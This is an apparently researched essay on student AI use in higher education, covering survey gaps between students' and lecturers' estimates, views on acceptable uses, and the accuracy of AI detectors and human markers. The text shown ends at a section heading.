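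Agreement between the two figures wouldn't prove that lecturers were right. If AI was involved in 60% of students' work, for example, both groups underestimated it. The British result also may not hold elsewhere. *Nearly Half of UK University Study Tasks Done with AI* (Turner, 2025) reports that Coursera's 2025 survey covered more than 4,200 students and lecturers in five countries, and that American students put their own figure at only 38%.

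Coursera sells training, so it has a commercial interest in how universities respond to AI. In 2024, when lecturers seemed to overestimate students' use, its chief content officer, Marni Baker Stein, warned against restrictive policies and recommended AI literacy programmes. In 2025, when the estimates agreed, she recommended AI training across whole institutions. The company would probably have recommended training whatever the survey found, though this doesn't make the figures wrong.

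### Students overestimate each other too, or hide their own use

Students can see much more of what other students do than lecturers can, yet they show a similar gap. Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas anonymously surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago. According to The Hechinger Report, 60% said they used AI, but 90% believed that the average student there did. The researchers reasoned, as the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* explains, that the two figures should be about equal if everyone answers accurately, because the respondents and their peers belong to the same population.

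The researchers think the gap exists mainly because students are ashamed of using AI and hide it. When they asked another 98 undergraduates to explain the result, most pointed to shame or fear of seeming incompetent. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas put the true share at about 90%, partly because he sees ChatGPT open on students' laptops when he walks around his classroom.

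This evidence that students hide their AI use is fairly weak. The 98 students were guessing at other people's motives, just as the first group had guessed at other people's behaviour. One of them suggested the opposite explanation, that a few heavy users lead everyone else to assume that most students rely on AI. What Imas sees on laptops is better evidence that AI use is common, but he said he had no idea what the students were using it for.

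The 30-point gap may also come partly from the question. If 60% of students use AI, the average student uses it, and someone who knew the exact figure could correctly say so. 90% of students could therefore give that answer without anyone hiding or overestimating anything. The answers about frequency are harder to explain this way. The most common answer about students' own use was zero to one day a week, while the median answer about other students was four to five days.

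A newer American survey shows that the gap depends heavily on the kind of use. *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of a national sample of 1,003 students. The table shows the main results, as reported in *Students Say They Don’t Use AI in Harmful Ways, but Peers Do* (Whitford, 2026).

| Use of AI | Students who say they do it | Students who say their peers do it |
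|---|---|---|
| Explaining difficult concepts | 61% | 58% |
| Outlining papers or projects | 35% | 50% |
| Summarising assigned readings | 39% | 60% |
| Drafting essays | 23% | 54% |
| Getting problem-set answers without taking time to understand them | 11% | 49% |
| Pasting in AI text with little editing | 8% | 50% |

The gap is largest for the uses that students would be most embarrassed to admit, which fits the idea that students hide them. But Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon also suggest that students may overestimate how often their peers cheat, or may report the worst behaviour they have seen in anyone. They could not rule out the last explanation, but noted that the figures for students and their peers match well for some other uses. This match is weak evidence against that explanation, because students are unlikely to remember a classmate asking a chatbot to explain a concept as bad behaviour.

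Suppose that only 8% of students paste in AI text with little editing. A student who knows the habits of eight randomly chosen classmates then has about an even chance of knowing at least one who does it (1 − 0.92⁸ ≈ 0.49). In the worst case, where students answer "my peers do this" whenever they know of one case, about half would truthfully give that answer.

Courses that allow AI offer a better test, since students there have less reason to hide their use. *Insights from Social Shaping Theory* (2024) describes one such programming course, where 148 students still rated their peers' AI use well above what those peers reported.

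Embarrassment could still have led students in that course to under-report their AI use, but fear of punishment is an unlikely explanation, so some of the gap was probably real overestimation. *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning* (2026) goes too far the other way by attributing the whole gap between students' reported use and their estimates of their peers' use to under-reporting, because that assumes students know how much their classmates use AI.

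Some studies find little or no overestimation, but their results depend on what counts as use. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) reports that students at Middlebury College in Vermont guessed that 64.5% of their peers regularly used generative AI for schoolwork. This was close to the 62.0% who said they used it at least a few times a month. But only about 37% used it at least a few times a week, and if that is what "regularly" means, the guess was more than 27 points too high.

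*A Scaffolded GenAI Lab in Early Undergraduate CS* (2025) reports that computing students underestimated how many of their peers used AI. About 75% used it for homework at least occasionally, but only half thought that three-quarters or more of their peers did. However, only 32% used it moderately or very often, while 85% thought that at least half of their peers used it. If only moderate or very frequent use counts, most of these students overestimated how many of their peers used AI.

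The Hechinger Report compares the Chicago result with research on drinking, which the Chicago researchers did not do. Students often overestimate how many of their peers drink heavily, and those who think everyone does it are more likely to do it too. More than 25 years ago, many American colleges began publicising that most students drank in moderation. Fewer students then said they drank heavily, according to some public health officials, but such a campaign could also make heavy drinkers less willing to admit it.

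Beliefs about AI could spread its use in the same way. In Dartmouth College's national survey, 39% of students felt they had to use AI because their peers did (Dartmouth, 2026). Publishing the low rates of use that students report for themselves might relieve that pressure. But if students are hiding their use, those rates would give honest students false reassurance.

### Why lecturers might guess high

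A lecturer who finds a chatbot's reply left in an essay will probably remember it long after she has forgotten the 30 ordinary essays she marked that week. In College Board's *Faculty Express Near-Universal Concern That Student AI Use Undermines Original Writing* (2026), 74% of American lecturers reported that students were using AI to write essays. A few cases are enough to make that report true, so it isn't an overestimate, but lecturers can easily go on to assume that most students do this.

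Talk about AI may have a similar effect. One student quoted in *LLM Use, Cheating, and Academic Integrity in Software Engineering Education* (2026) wrote that "every single classmate" was using some AI tool. Lecturers who hear such remarks from students and colleagues have few ways to check them.

In Times Higher Education's *Students ‘not using AI as much as academics think’* (2024), Baker Stein offered another explanation: lecturers use AI a lot themselves and assume students do too. In Coursera's 2024 survey, 69% of lecturers used it often or all the time. But the German lecturers used AI less than their students, so assuming that students were like themselves would have made them guess too low. The British figures don't fit the explanation well either, because the share of lecturers using AI all the time rose from 21% to 33% in a year while their average estimate of students' use hardly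 moved.

The explanation fits students better. The German students assumed that lecturers' habits resembled their own, and at Middlebury, groups that used AI more gave higher estimates of their peers' use.

Many lecturers may not know how much their students use AI. Albers and colleagues cite interviews with 20 university lecturers from nine countries, nearly all of whom said they did not know. People asked for a percentage they don't know may choose one near the middle of the scale, and the British lecturers' estimates of 43% and 46% are both close to 50%. Lecturers who guessed this way would seem too suspicious when students reported 24% and accurate when students reported 48%, even if they knew equally little both times.

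## Where do students and lecturers draw the line?

Students and lecturers mostly agree that using AI as a study aid is acceptable and that submitting an essay written by a chatbot is not. They disagree most about work in which AI supplied the wording but the student supplied the ideas or edited the text heavily.

### Eleven ways to use AI on an essay

The most detailed comparison is Andrews (2026), *The Perceived Boundaries of Acceptable AI Use in EFL Writing*, which surveyed 280 students and 32 lecturers in English as a foreign language (EFL) courses at a university in Japan. They rated 11 uses of AI from 1 (completely acceptable) to 4 (completely unacceptable), giving their personal views and assuming that the student had received no specific instructions. The table shows the average ratings, and anything above 2.5 leans towards unacceptable.

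| Use of AI | Lecturers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Finding sources | 1.28 | 1.88 |
| Summarising a difficult article, then writing in one's own words | 1.69 | 2.04 |
| Brainstorming as a starting point for one's own ideas | 1.69 | 1.66 |
| Brainstorming and using the best of the AI's ideas | 2.09 | 2.33 |
| Closely following an AI outline | 2.94 | 2.52 |
| Checking grammar and spelling, then correcting them oneself | 1.41 | 1.65 |
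| Rephrasing one's own sentences to sound more natural | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Translating one's own Japanese essay into English | 3.69 | 2.76 |
| Submitting AI text after heavy editing | 3.06 | 2.35 |
| Submitting AI text after light editing | 3.31 | 3.01 |
| Submitting AI text unchanged | 3.88 | 3.60 |

The lecturers were hardly stricter than the students overall, with average ratings of 2.49 and 2.38 across all 11 uses. But they distinguished more sharply between uses, being more lenient than students about searching, summarising and proofreading, and stricter about translation and AI-written text. Part of this contrast may come from disagreement among the students, whose ratings varied more than the lecturers' on every item. When people disagree, their average tends to be near the middle of the scale.

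After Andrews corrected for the number of comparisons, statistically significant differences between students and lecturers remained for four uses of AI: finding sources, translating, submitting AI text unchanged, and submitting it after heavy editing. The averages clearly show that students were stricter than lecturers about finding sources, although Andrews writes the opposite in places. The department broadly discouraged AI, so some students may have been wary of any use, although they were asked in the survey to set the rules aside.

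Heavily edited AI text is the only use in the table that students on average accepted and lecturers rejected. Students may give credit for the work of editing, while lecturers may care more about where the text came from. A student who spends three hours reworking a chatbot's draft may well feel that the result is hers, but her lecturer may have set the essay to make her practise drafting.

Opinions on using AI for planning were similarly divided. Both groups accepted AI brainstorming, but lecturers leaned against following an AI outline closely, while students were split almost evenly. This difference could be due to chance, but it would make sense, because a student who follows an AI outline closely has let the AI decide how the argument goes.

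Andrews didn't ask about having AI explain a concept. The nearest evidence on whether students consider this cheating is a spring 2025 survey of 3,164 students and 166 lecturers at the University of Central Florida, reported in *Understanding the Generative AI Divide* (DeStefano, Hackney and Moskal, 2026). Only 17% of the students thought it was cheating to use AI as a study assistant. The figure was 18% for brainstorming, 29% for editing papers, 74% for take-home exams, 81% for writing complete papers and 84% for in-class exams. The researchers asked only students this question, so the survey can't show whether lecturers would agree.

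The amount of AI text matters to students too. DeStefano and colleagues cite a study by Lund and others in which 84% of students said having ChatGPT write an entire paper was major misconduct, but only 51% said the same of AI-generated paragraphs.

In February 2026, Contractor and Reyes asked 51 American undergraduates and 50 lecturers whether AI mainly works with the student or does the work for them on each of ten tasks. On average, 49% of students and 40% of lecturers said that it works with the student. The two groups ranked the tasks similarly, with a correlation of 0.74. With the two groups weighted equally, 62% said that AI works with the student when it explains a concept, but only 22% said so when it summarises a text.

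But people don't always object when AI does a task for a student. The lecturers in Japan readily accepted AI summaries of difficult articles, probably because their courses taught writing in English. A history lecturer who wants students to learn to read difficult articles has more reason to object. Using AI to write essays is harder to excuse on the grounds that the course teaches something else. Most of Contractor and Reyes's respondents said that AI does this work for the student, and they rated essay writing among the most important tasks for learning. About 82% thought that using AI for it reduces learning, the highest figure for any of the ten tasks.

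### Is help from AI worse than help from a person?

Editing Research, a Brigham Young University website, summarises a study in which John Gallagher and Kyle Wagner tested whether people judge help from AI differently from help from a person. They asked 915 students and writing lecturers to rate the honesty of ten scenarios in which a student worked with either an AI or a person. Students and lecturers differed over how dishonest the scenarios were, but both considered it more dishonest to have an AI produce text than to have a person do it. They saw help with brainstorming and revising as the most honest, whether it came from an AI or a person.

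This harsher view of AI text is hard to justify by authorship alone, because a student who submits a friend's paragraph has written no more of it than one who submits a chatbot's. Respondents may have imagined that a friend would also talk the paragraph through with the student. One practical reason for stricter rules on AI is that a chatbot can write far more essays for students than a friend would be willing to.

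Gallagher and Wagner published their study in April 2024, and opinions may have changed since then. In *When Does It Become Cheating?* (2026), computing students called help from AI "trivial cheating" more often than help from other people. This doesn't show which they thought was worse, because trivial cheating falls between no cheating and serious cheating. They were much more likely to say "serious cheating" when a student looked for help online during an open-note exam. Students therefore seem to consider the setting as well as the source of help, which fits the high figures for exams in Central Florida.

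Students can also be strict about their lecturers' AI use. In *To Use or Not to Use* (2026), 56% of 156 students thought they should be allowed to use AI in assignments, but only 37% supported lecturers using it to grade them. About a quarter supported AI use by students but not by lecturers. This looks like a double standard, though a student could argue that a grade should reflect the lecturer's own judgement, much as lecturers argue that an essay should reflect the student's own thinking.

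More than a third of those students opposed AI in both roles. Lecturers are divided as well. In *Auto-assessment of assessment*, a survey of 117 university staff, mostly in Iraq and Britain, 55% said AI-generated content should be allowed and 45% said it should not. The two surveys show disagreement within each group, but the similar majorities don't show that students and lecturers agree, because the surveys covered different people and used different questions.

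### Do lecturers dislike AI more than students do?

DeStefano and colleagues found that students in Central Florida were much more hopeful than lecturers about AI's effect on learning, averaging 4.0 on a five-point scale against the lecturers' 2.8. But lecturers were more positive on most other questions. They agreed more strongly that AI skills would be important at work (4.2 against 3.4), that AI would improve their own work (3.4 against 2.8) and that it was good for humanity (2.9 against 2.6).

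Lecturers' doubts seem to be mainly about education. A lecturer can use AI for her own work and still want first-year students to do without it, without contradicting herself. In *How Physics Professors Use and Frame Generative AI Tools* (2025), professors were generally sceptical about using AI for first drafts or formulating ideas, yet some had used it to write grant proposals and thought that was acceptable.

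Although 88% of the Central Florida students were familiar with the idea of generative AI, 48% said they were not currently using it for academic work. According to the paper's abstract, only about a quarter were using it, but this seems to be the share who often used it for a particular purpose, such as studying (26%) or writing papers (21%). These answers are from spring 2025 and probably understate students' use today.

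Both groups rated their own knowledge of AI fairly highly. Lecturers felt more comfortable using AI tools than students did (3.7 against 3.2), and were more aware of privacy problems and of how hard AI writing is to recognise. Students found it easier to learn to use the tools. Nobody tested either group's knowledge, so some of these differences may reflect confidence.

Some 76% of students said no lecturer had ever taught them to use AI, and 43% had never come across a discussion of its ethics in a course. Yet 40% of lecturers said they discussed the ethics in all their courses. Both figures could be right, since those students may not have taken those lecturers' courses. The 166 lecturers who replied may also have been unusually interested in the subject.

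The lecturers wanted training themselves. About six in ten asked for help designing assessments that AI can't easily complete, and almost as many wanted help using AI in their teaching. Only 5% said they needed no support.

In a survey at a single institution, Song also found students more positive than staff about what they could gain from AI. Staff varied so much in their use and expertise that many would have struggled to recognise a good educational use of AI or tell whether their students were using it well. But the students' own use was fairly narrow, mainly improving their language and producing text.

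When students choose from a list of AI uses, explanations often rank first. In *Exploring Student Perception on Gen AI Adoption in Higher Education* (2026), 69% of students said that AI helped them understand concepts and 64% that it helped them brainstorm. But essays and reports were prominent when students answered in their own words, which may be a sign of under-reporting, according to the paper.

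Carrigan (2026), in *New paper*, explains "imagined affordances", the idea behind Song's study. People use a tool only for purposes they can imagine it serving. A lecturer who thinks of a chatbot as an essay machine will probably suspect cheating when a student mentions using one. A student who thinks of it the same way may never ask it to test her on last week's lecture.

The size of the gap in attitudes also depends on how researchers measure it. For *Methodological Variation in Studying Staff and Student Perceptions of AI*, Gerard, Macleod and colleagues (2026) collected 292 written comments from staff and students at Ulster University and scored each as positive, neutral or negative. No two groups differed significantly. In focus groups at the same university, staff were more critical than students, and one lecturer said that students were "becoming lazier". Both results are weak because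 only 31 of the comments came from teaching staff, too few to rule out a real difference, and only three lecturers took part in the focus groups.

### What explains the differences

Lecturers might be more sceptical because they have had worse experiences with AI. In *Evaluating artificial intelligence large language models in dental education*, students at an American dental school rated their experience with AI tools at 4.35 out of 5, and lecturers rated theirs at 3.77. Lecturers were also about twice as likely to feel strongly that they needed more training (48% against 23%). In the Ulster focus groups, the more proficient users spoke more positively about AI. But people who like a tool tend to practise with it, so their enthusiasm may have made them proficient.

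The Central Florida lecturers are a problem for this explanation, because they were more comfortable with AI than their students but more pessimistic about its effect on learning. DeStefano and colleagues suggest that students value the immediate help, while lecturers think about the long-term effect on critical thinking. If so, training lecturers to use AI may be worthwhile but won't necessarily lead them to share the students' view. Ulster's support staff offer a further clue, though there were only four of them. They had plenty of experience with AI and were positive about it, but they don't teach or mark.

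Opinions also vary by discipline. Paredes Paez, Cheatham and Wu (2025) point out in *I Didn't Know That Was Cheating* that programmers routinely build on code they find online. Computer science lecturers differ on how far students may do the same. Much of the skill in a literature essay is in the wording, so borrowed text replaces more of what the student is supposed to show than borrowed code does. At Middlebury College, Contractor and Reyes found that humanities students were 35 percentage points less likely than natural scientists to say that AI improved their understanding of course material, after adjusting for characteristics such as gender and year of study. A literature student and her lecturer may therefore agree with each other more than either does with people in computer science.

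In Andrews's translation scenario, a student thought up and wrote a whole essay in Japanese, then used AI to translate it into English. The lecturers rejected this almost as firmly as pasting in AI text, which is understandable on a course meant to teach written English. If a physics student did the same with a laboratory report, the physics would still be entirely her own work. Most of the physics professors saw no harm in using AI to refine language, especially for non-native English speakers.

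All the lecturers in Andrews's study were native English speakers from abroad, so the survey can't separate the effect of being a lecturer from that of being a native speaker. Japanese lecturers might have judged translation differently. Andrews cites earlier research in Japan in which foreign lecturers viewed AI slightly more positively than their Japanese colleagues did.

Much of the remaining disagreement depends on whether people value the finished text or the process of writing it. One physics professor contrasted "fixing commas" with drafting, which she equated with thinking. Another professor thought it was fine to take a first draft from ChatGPT and keep reworking it. That makes sense if the quality of the result is what matters, as it is for a grant proposal.

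A first-year essay on the causes of the First World War is nearly the opposite case. The student is supposed to benefit from writing it, and nobody else needs the text. But the lecturer usually marks only the finished essay, so students have good reason to think that it is what counts. Students who accept heavily edited AI text may just be following the marking criteria.

People who agree that the process matters can still disagree about particular uses. Many of the Middlebury students who commented on AI policy wanted to allow uses that help students learn and restrict those that replace learning, but they disagreed about which uses fell into each group.

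### Students' own worries about learning

Students also worry about what AI does to their skills. For *Students' negative perceptions of the use of artificial intelligence in academic writing*, Boillos and Idoiaga-Mondragon (2026) asked 314 education students at a Spanish public university to name the first three negative aspects of using AI for academic writing that came to mind, and then to explain their answers. Software divided the text into short segments and sorted them into six groups by the words they shared. The researchers then named the groups.

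| Worry | Share of classified text |
|---|---|
| AI is an unreliable source of information | 20.9% |
| Loss of one's own ideas and reflection | 20.9% |
| Laziness and passivity | 17.9% |
| Failure to develop academic writing skills | 14.5% |
| Loss of creativity | 14.1% |
| Effect on grades, including getting caught | 11.7% |

About two-thirds of the classified text was about lost skills, ideas, creativity or effort, and only 12% was about grades. One first-year student wrote that with AI "you are not thinking for yourself". Lecturers say much the same. These students were training to teach or do other educational work, so they may think about learning more than most students do.

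The percentages are shares of text, so they don't show how many students had each worry. The question asked only for negatives, so even someone who happily uses ChatGPT every day could have named three drawbacks. The answers date from March to June 2024, and nearly half of the students were in their first year. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, so students might now worry less about unreliable information. They might also worry more about laziness, because a better chatbot leaves them with less to do.

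In Central Florida, lecturers seemed far more worried than students about AI replacing thought. About 83% of lecturers saw people using AI to bypass thinking as a challenge, while about 22% of the students who commented on AI's challenges mentioned this. But lecturers chose from a list, which tends to produce higher figures, whereas students had to come up with their own answers. Students most often complained about inaccurate output (34%), followed by cheating and plagiarism (26%), while 13% mentioned over-reliance and 9% a loss of creativity.

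Some lecturers in *Faculty Experience with Generative AI Integration into the Teaching and Learning Process* (2026) feared that all writing would become the same if everyone used AI. The Spanish students had a similar concern about losing their originality. The research that DeStefano and colleagues reviewed also suggests that students and lecturers both expect AI to do more harm than good to critical thinking, problem-solving and motivation, though students are more optimistic about its effect on their academic performance.

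These views are compatible, because AI can help a student finish tonight's problem set and still leave her worse at solving problems alone. At Middlebury, 69% of students said that AI improved their understanding of course materials, and 58% said it improved their ability to learn. Contractor and Reyes report that access to AI raised test scores in a separate experiment at the college. A week later, the gains had lasted among students who worked with the AI but faded among those who let it do the work for them. The two kinds of students may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about the subject. Other experiments have steered randomly chosen learners towards working with the AI, which raised their later unaided test scores in some cases but not all.

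## Can lecturers or software tell who used AI?

The best AI detectors rarely flag text written without AI, but they can miss much of the text that AI wrote. They also can't distinguish permitted help from forbidden help. Lecturers who rely on their own reading do much worse on average, although a few people who use chatbots heavily are very good at spotting AI text.

### What a detector measures

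Universities have long used similarity checkers to catch plagiarism. These search for passages that match existing texts, and the marker can open the source and compare. The University of Kentucky points out in its guidance that AI detectors work very differently. A chatbot's essay usually has no original to match, so the software relies on style. Goldbach (2026), who spent a decade building plagiarism tools, recalls in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that nobody could argue with a matched sentence and a publication date. A detector produces a number but doesn't show why it flagged the text.

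*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) divides detectors into three families. The simplest use a language model to calculate how predictable each word is, given the words before it. In "The First World War began in 1914", for example, the last word is very predictable. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so predictable text looks more like AI. The second family also uses these probabilities, but in subtler ways, such as comparing two models' probabilities for the same text. The third family, classifiers, learns to separate human from AI writing by training on many labelled examples of both.

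None of these methods records how the student wrote the essay. Someone who writes plain, conventional sentences can produce the same patterns as a chatbot, so a high score can make AI use more likely but can't prove it. Some detectors report a probability, while Turnitin reports how much of the text it attributes to AI, so a Turnitin score of 60% doesn't mean there is a 60% chance that the student used AI.

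A detector flags a text as AI-written when the text's score passes a cut-off. A higher cut-off produces fewer false positives (human-written texts wrongly flagged as AI) but misses more AI text. Turnitin accepts this trade-off. It doesn't report AI shares below 20% and says it keeps false positives under 1%.

### How often detectors are wrong

Lucky Atamhenwan, an academic at Central Queensland University who also founded an AI company, tested Turnitin on 81 essays, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026). Some were written by people, some by chatbots, and the rest by both. Turnitin flagged none of the entirely human essays, but it consistently misjudged how much of the mixed essays AI had written. Its score was often too high when the true share was between 15% and 40%, and was too low when the share was between 70% and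 100%.

The study is too small to confirm a false positive rate below 1%. Even if people had written all 81 essays, a detector that wrongly flags 3% of human texts would have had about a one in twelve chance of flagging none. THE Journal's *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks* (2023) reported that Turnitin's own evidence for the figure included a test on 800,000 pieces of academic writing from before ChatGPT.

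Independent researchers have since run similar tests on other detectors, with good results. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) analysed nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of the people who applied before they could have used ChatGPT, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. Each applicant wrote about five essays, so the error rate per essay was lower. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) found that Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 old scientific abstracts. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram correctly classified all 200 human texts and all the AI texts.

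These results are hard to reconcile with a much-quoted test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) cites the test, and Goldbach repeated the figure in November 2026. But the test dates from 2023 and is poor evidence about the best detectors today. Isley and colleagues looked for extra false positives among international applicants and those who had taken English tests, and found none.

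Some detectors still fail badly. Park and colleagues ran 13 publicly available, non-commercial detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022. The false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100% on the same texts. After human editors improved the English, some detectors became more likely to flag the manuscripts and others less likely. One of the researchers works for the editing company, but the range is so wide that this hardly matters. A lecturer who doesn't know a detector's error rate can learn almost nothing from its result.

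The type of work also matters. *Trusting AI to detect AI?* (2026) tested 13 commercial and open detectors on more than 280,000 samples of real student work. The detectors did acceptably on long theses but failed systematically on short coursework and computer code. They were also biased against science and engineering, where writing is more formulaic. Short texts contain less stylistic evidence, as *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) explains. But the admissions essays were only 250 to 500 words long and produced few false positives, so the failures on short coursework may be partly due to weaker detectors or to AI text that the detectors missed.

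Missed AI text is the larger problem for the better detectors. Nakajima and Mizuno had 23 AI models rewrite scientific abstracts, and Pangram missed between 6.5% and 80% of the rewrites, depending on the model. The researchers also trained their own detectors on text from a company's earlier models and tested them on its newer ones. These detectors still caught most rewrites by most new models, but in the worst case the detection rate fell from above 99% to 3.8%. Results for student essays might differ, but an accuracy figure can go out of date within months. Pangram retired the tested version soon after the study was finished.

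The same study shows a risk for lecturers who consult several detectors. Each of the 23 detectors wrongly flagged about 1% of human-written abstracts, but counting an abstract as AI-written if any one of them flagged it raised the error rate to 12%.

For universities that allow some AI use, texts that mix human and AI writing are probably the hardest case. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of a set of abstracts published between 2013 and 2015. After AI lightly edited the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. Whether these flags are errors depends on which rule applies. Under Manchester's "AI Prohibited" label, they would point to a real breach, but "AI Minimal" allows copy editing, so the same flag could start a case against a student who had followed the rules.

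In Atamhenwan's study, Turnitin often overstated light AI use, so a student whose module allowed AI to polish her prose could get a score suggesting that AI did far more. This casts doubt on his conclusion that students who use AI openly and within the rules "have nothing to fear".

### How well lecturers recognise AI text

In Coursera's 2025 survey, only 26% of British lecturers were confident that they could detect AI-generated work, down from 42% a year earlier, according to FE News. They may have been just as bad at detecting it in 2024 but less aware of this. In *Do teachers spot AI?* (2024), 89 novice and 200 experienced teachers could not pick out ChatGPT's texts among student essays, and both groups were overconfident.

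*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 recent studies of how well people recognise AI-generated text, images and voices. Average accuracy for academic texts and application statements was 58%, when guessing would normally give 50%. University lecturers in Germany correctly recognised 57% of AI texts but mistook 36% of human texts for AI. Trainee teachers judging school essays were right 49.9% of the time. By contrast, two people who rated applications to a physical therapy programme identified 97% and 99% of the AI-generated statements.

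Such tests may even overstate how well markers detect AI, because participants know to look for it. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) secretly submitted work written entirely by AI in five undergraduate psychology modules at a British university. Markers failed to detect 94% of it and graded it, on average, half a grade boundary higher than real students' work. In *The Impact Of Generative AI On Academic Integrity Of Authentic Assessments* (2025), AI-generated answers to tasks that imitate professional work also passed the scrutiny of experienced academics.

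People can do much better than this. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes an experiment with five people who regularly used AI for writing. Their majority verdict was wrong on only one of 300 articles. But most essays aren't marked by five experts. In a memo to lecturers at Washington State University, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, Davis (2026) cites research in which individual experts wrongly flagged 4% or more of human texts. If five experts each wrongly flagged 4% and made their mistakes independently, a majority of them would wrongly flag fewer than one human text in 1,000.

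The admissions study's result falls between these. Five admissions officers rated up to 100 essays on how likely it was that AI had written them. Given one AI essay and one human essay, they would have rated the AI essay more suspicious about 70% of the time. Isley and colleagues had to treat GPTZero's labels as correct because they didn't know who had used AI. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating.

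*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) notes that studies in this field differ in almost every respect, including the genre, the language and the AI model, so it is hard to say why their results vary. People who use chatbots regularly seem to be better at spotting AI text, but a typical lecturer's feeling that an essay "sounds like AI" is weak evidence.

### What a flag means among 1,000 essays

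How far a lecturer can trust a flag depends on both the detector's error rates and the share of essays that AI wrote. Turnitin (2026) announced that since October 2025, its detector had classed more than 80% of the text as AI-written in about 15% of essays, up from 3% in April 2023. Both shares are the detector's own estimates, but they are plausible enough to use in an example.

Suppose that AI wrote 150 of 1,000 essays and students wrote the other 850 without it. If the detector catches 80% of AI essays, an invented figure, it would flag 120 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the students' own essays, the maximum rate Turnitin claims, it would flag eight or nine of those. About 93% of its flags would then be correct.

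If AI wrote only 30 of the essays, the same detector would flag 24 of them and about ten essays by honest students, so only 71% of its flags would be correct.

The table also includes a worse detector, with an invented false positive rate of 10%, and a lecturer who is as accurate as the German lecturers in Ramos's review.

| Who judges | Essays AI wrote | AI essays flagged | Honest students flagged | Correct flags |
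|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, 1% false positives | 150 | 120 | 8 or 9 | 93% |
| Detector, 1% false positives | 30 | 24 | about 10 | 71% |
| Detector, 10% false positives | 150 | 120 | 85 | 59% |
| Detector, 10% false positives | 30 | 24 | 97 | 20% |
| Lecturer | 150 | about 86 | 306 | 22% |
| Lecturer | 30 | about 17 | about 349 | 5% |

The lecturer's results are so poor partly because participants had to classify every text. A real marker can choose to report only the most obvious cases, and would then accuse far fewer honest students but miss more AI essays.

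Even a 1% error rate adds up over a degree. If a student submits 40 pieces of work, and a detector has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, there is a 33% chance that it will flag at least one of them. In practice the errors probably aren't independent. A detector may repeatedly flag a student whose natural style resembles a chatbot's, while never flagging most students.

Washington State University put 148,547 pieces of work through Turnitin in autumn 2024. Davis calculated that a 1% error rate would mean about 1,485 false positives. That is a little too high, because it assumes that students wrote everything themselves. If AI had written 15% of the work, the figure would be about 1,260. The university cancelled the detector in February 2026, partly because of students' distress over accusations. AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors*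 (2026) reports that other American universities are also turning away from detectors.

Washington State University's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* records that the cancellation came in the middle of a semester and that lecturers would have benefited from more notice. Unauthorized AI use remained a problem after they lost the tool.

Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the university's hearings on AI misuse cleared the student because the detector's result was the only evidence. Some of those students may well have used AI. *Heads we win, tails you lose* (2026) argues that detector scores don't meet the balance-of-probabilities standard. It adds that checking a score against the essay's style, other detectors or the student's past work introduces confirmation bias instead of independent evidence. Atamhenwan disagrees, and would treat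 a score above 60% as "one key indicator" alongside the university's policies and how open the student has been.

The table's 93% is far above the 50% that a panel needs, but it supports Atamhenwan only if the assumed share and error rates fit the assessment, and a panel rarely knows them. A second detector may also react to the same plain style as the first, and a lecturer who has seen a high score will find bland paragraphs more suspicious. An invented reference, or a student who can't explain her own argument, is better evidence because it doesn't depend on style. A score therefore seems a reasonable basis for asking a student about her work, as Turnitin recommends, but a poor one for a verdict.

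Detectors are more useful for estimating AI use across a group than for judging individuals. In the 2025 admissions round, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants, although the programme had explicitly banned generative AI. With an error rate below 1%, false positives can explain very little of that. Unlike the survey figures, this one doesn't depend on anyone admitting to AI use. Applicants aren't typical students, and an admissions essay earns no mark, but the result shows that a ban on unsupervised AI use can fail on a large scale.

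### When suspicion lowers the mark

A lecturer who can't prove misconduct can still give a lower mark. Luo and Dawson's research included interviews with 33 academics in China's Greater Bay Area, among them the lecturers who changed their minds once they learned that the guidelines allowed declared use. Some of their universities had no specific AI policy. Humanities lecturers were more likely to criticise AI use and deduct marks for it, according to Times Higher Education. Luo and Dawson note that lecturers often don't tell students what they expect about AI. We can't tell from 33 interviews how common this is or how many marks students lose.

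In the admissions experiment, the officers also rated each essay's quality, and their rating fell by about 0.1 points for every step up the six-point scale of suspicion. Isley and colleagues adjusted this estimate for a separate measure of quality and for whether GPTZero classed the essay as AI-written. GPTZero's classification made no clear difference to the ratings. The officers seem to have penalised essays that looked like AI to them, including some that applicants had probably written themselves.

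Lecturers can legitimately deduct marks for clichés, wrong references or a misconception that they corrected in class, because these are faults even if a student wrote every word. Luo and Dawson similarly propose that lecturers could mark work down for AI use itself if, and only if, it kept students from showing that they had met the outcomes being assessed. For example, a language student who had AI write her text would lose marks because the task was meant to show her writing skills.

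This is fairer than an unspoken penalty and tells students in advance what matters. But unless a student declares her AI use, the lecturer still has to judge whether she used it, with the same uncertainty as before.

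## What does suspicion do to students and teaching?

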